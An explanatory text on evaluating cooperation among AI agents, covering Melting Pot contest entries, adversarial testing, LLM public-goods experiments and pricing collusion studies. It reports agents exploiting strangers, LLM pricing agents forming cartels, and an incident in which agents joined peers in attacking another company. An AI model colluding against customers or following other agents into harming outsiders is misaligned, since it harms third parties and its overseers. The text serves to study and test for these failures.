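The ranking counted only the focal agents' rewards, so a high rank didn't show that an entry worked well with strangers. Entries that ranked high often left the background agents badly off. The winner was a set of hand-written rules. In Territory, where agents claim walls and can eliminate one another, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence as a stranger and attacked it if they could reach it. In one recording from the contest, two focal agents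 kill the only background agent and then divide the territory peacefully. In a recording of Clean Up, focal agents start cleaning so that a reciprocating background agent will join in, then leave it to clean while they eat.

These agents cooperated within their group and exploited everyone else, either because they had learned to or because their programmers had written them that way. Another weakness was that the top two teams did extremely well in some of the four games and very badly in others, which their average scores hid. The teams had also received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios during a practice phase and could adjust their agents in response, so the scenarios were not completely new to them.

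In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries according to what each scenario demanded. If an agent does well only in scenarios that require no cooperative ability, its high score is little evidence of cooperation. Top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios of this kind, and some lower-ranked entries were more cooperative. A designer can avoid mistaking a high score for cooperation by reporting results separately for scenarios that require cooperation, and by also recording the strangers' rewards, as Leibo and colleagues suggested in 2021. Trivedi and colleagues concluded after the contest that using several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial entries.

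*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that applied the idea to language-model agents. The contest tested whether agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with varied partners in situations described in words.

### Training an adversary

Held-out partners reveal only the weaknesses they happen to exploit. To search for other weaknesses, the designer can freeze the repaired agents and train a new agent to maximise only its own reward against them.

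Suppose the running example lasts 20 rounds and the adversary can learn when it ends. Two cooperators get 60 each.

| Repaired agent | Adversary's best total | Repaired agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 80 | 0 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 61 | 57 |

The adversary can take 20 extra points from the unconditional cooperator but only 1 from Tit-for-Tat, by defecting in the last round, when Tit-for-Tat can no longer respond. A designer should allow for such small gains or make the length of the game unpredictable.

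An adversary may find nothing because it failed to learn. Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters" directly on individual Melting Pot scenarios, for up to a billion steps, to estimate the best possible scores. In some competitive games, the exploiters did worse than ordinary agents because the background agents were too strong for a beginner to learn from. In Clean Up and Harvest, the exploiters failed because they were selfish in games that required cooperation.

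A designer can guard against both problems by starting some adversaries as copies of the repaired agents, so that they already know the game, and training others as a team with a shared reward. It also helps to run the same training against an agent that always cooperates. If the adversary doesn't earn most of the 80 points available there, its failure against Tit-for-Tat is weak evidence that Tit-for-Tat is hard to exploit.

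### Switching the intervention off

To test whether cooperation lasts, a designer can stop rewarding agents for cooperating, but the agents must keep learning during the test. If their policies are frozen, they will go on cooperating however much they could gain by defecting.

When researchers switched off the planner described earlier, full cooperation lasted only in the Stag Hunt. A collapse counts as a failure if the designer expected the agents to keep cooperating on their own. But if an operator intends to keep the planner running, it can still be a good repair for the other games, and switching it off in a test shows how much the group would lose if it broke down.

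A new version of a language model can have the same effect as switching off the repair, as when Fable 5 went back to proposing cartels. The designer should therefore repeat all seven tests whenever the underlying model changes.

### Cooperation out of habit

Changing the payoffs shows whether agents cooperate because of them. If agents defect when the temptation increases slightly, the repair was too fragile. If they keep cooperating when it no longer benefits anyone, they may be following a habit that will fail them in other situations.

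*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models for such habits. In its game, six agents start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the agents keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose what they have left with probability p. If each agent contributes 20 in total, the group reaches the target and each agent keeps 20. If no one contributes, each agent keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so contributing is better for the group only when p is above one half.

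GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave about 20 whether the risk was 10% or 100%. The fifth model, Grok 4.20, usually gave much more. Caution could explain some of the giving at low risk, but every model except Luna also gave when there was no risk and the money was wasted. When told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving at zero risk but still gave about 20 at 10% risk.

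Measuring only the share of groups that reached the target would have missed all this. Gemini and Grok groups both reached it every time, but the amount an agent could expect to keep, averaged over all levels of risk, was 20 units in the Gemini groups and 5 in the Grok groups. The best possible average was 25.5.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the target is out of reach, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without help. Contributing nothing is best in both cases, but no model consistently did so. The study's title is a little too strong, because the models responded to their partners. For every model but Grok, the type of partner explained at least 69% of the variation in giving, and the level of risk explained very little. But the models often responded in the wrong way. Qwen gave more when its partners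 gave nothing, and both Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the outcome was certain. Arithmetic errors may account for some of this waste, since the agents had to add up the pool themselves.

Groups that looked perfectly cooperative could also be fragile. Gemini agents almost always gave exactly 2 in every round, which left no room for a shortfall, and Qwen agents usually gave nothing in the last round. All-Gemini groups had never missed the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. Groups of Claude agents gave slightly more than needed and could absorb the loss. Held-out partners should therefore include one that cooperates until the final round and then stops.

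The number of agents also affected which model selection favoured. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tended to copy those that earned more. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, since whoever gives least in a group keeps most. At a risk of 90%, these groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. With 30 agents meeting in random groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of only seven or eight. A designer should test several sizes close to the one the system will have, and vary population size separately from group size.

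### When cooperation is the harm

A stable cartel could pass the first six tests, because its members earn more, share the profit evenly, punish defectors and need no outside help to continue. The harm it does shows up only in a test of how it affects outsiders.

Suppose several sellers buy a product for $10 each. When they compete, they charge $11 and 100 customers buy it, for a joint profit of $100. If they agree to charge $15, 60 customers still buy it, and the joint profit rises to $300. Those 60 pay $240 more in total. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, the 40 who stop buying lose another $80 of benefit. The agreement therefore leaves customers $320 worse off while raising the sellers' profit by $200.

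Simple learners can collude without exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners set prices in a simulated market with no prior knowledge of how it worked. The basic version had two sellers, and the researchers ran each setting 1,000 times. The learners consistently arrived at prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. If one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then prices gradually recovered. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but was still substantial with three or four.

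Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. They discuss an earlier experiment in which Q-learners with no memory of past actions restricted output even more than those with memory, although without memory they couldn't punish anyone. A designer can distinguish collusion from a failure to learn by forcing one seller to cut its price. If the others retaliate and later return to the old price, they are enforcing a cartel, but if they don't react, they may be competing badly. Customers overpay in either case, but better training might fix only the failure to learn.

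The conditions that support reciprocity also support cartels. Suppose n sellers share a profit of 1 per round equally. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, and after that nobody earns anything. With a discount factor of d, keeping to the agreement is worth 1/[n(1 − d)], so it pays when

d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Patient agents in small groups are therefore good at sustaining both kinds of cooperation.

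Calvano and colleagues' learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which limits the practical threat they pose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors might exploit such learners, and discusses whether newer systems without these weaknesses also collude.

In Anthropic's 2026 pricing game, language-model agents colluded almost at once. Three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list of offers.

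Anthropic counts both cases as collusion. The evidence is stronger for the agents with a private channel, because fierce competition between sellers with identical costs would also lead them to charge identical prices, just above the wholesale price. Settling the matter would require knowing how large the margin was and whether the other sellers punished one that undercut them.

Mixing different agents may make collusion harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of pricing algorithms use identical or nearly identical sellers, and examines whether sellers still collude when they differ. A test with copies of one model could overstate the risk of collusion in a varied market, so a designer should test both copies of one model and mixtures of different models.

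Agents can also collude on things other than prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an attack by OpenAI agents on another company, Hugging Face, in which the agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, had made them more willing to defer to other agents. A repair that makes agents more willing to go along with a group could also lead them to join in harming outsiders. To test this, the designer can place repaired agents in a group that is already harming an outsider and see whether they join in, refuse or report it.
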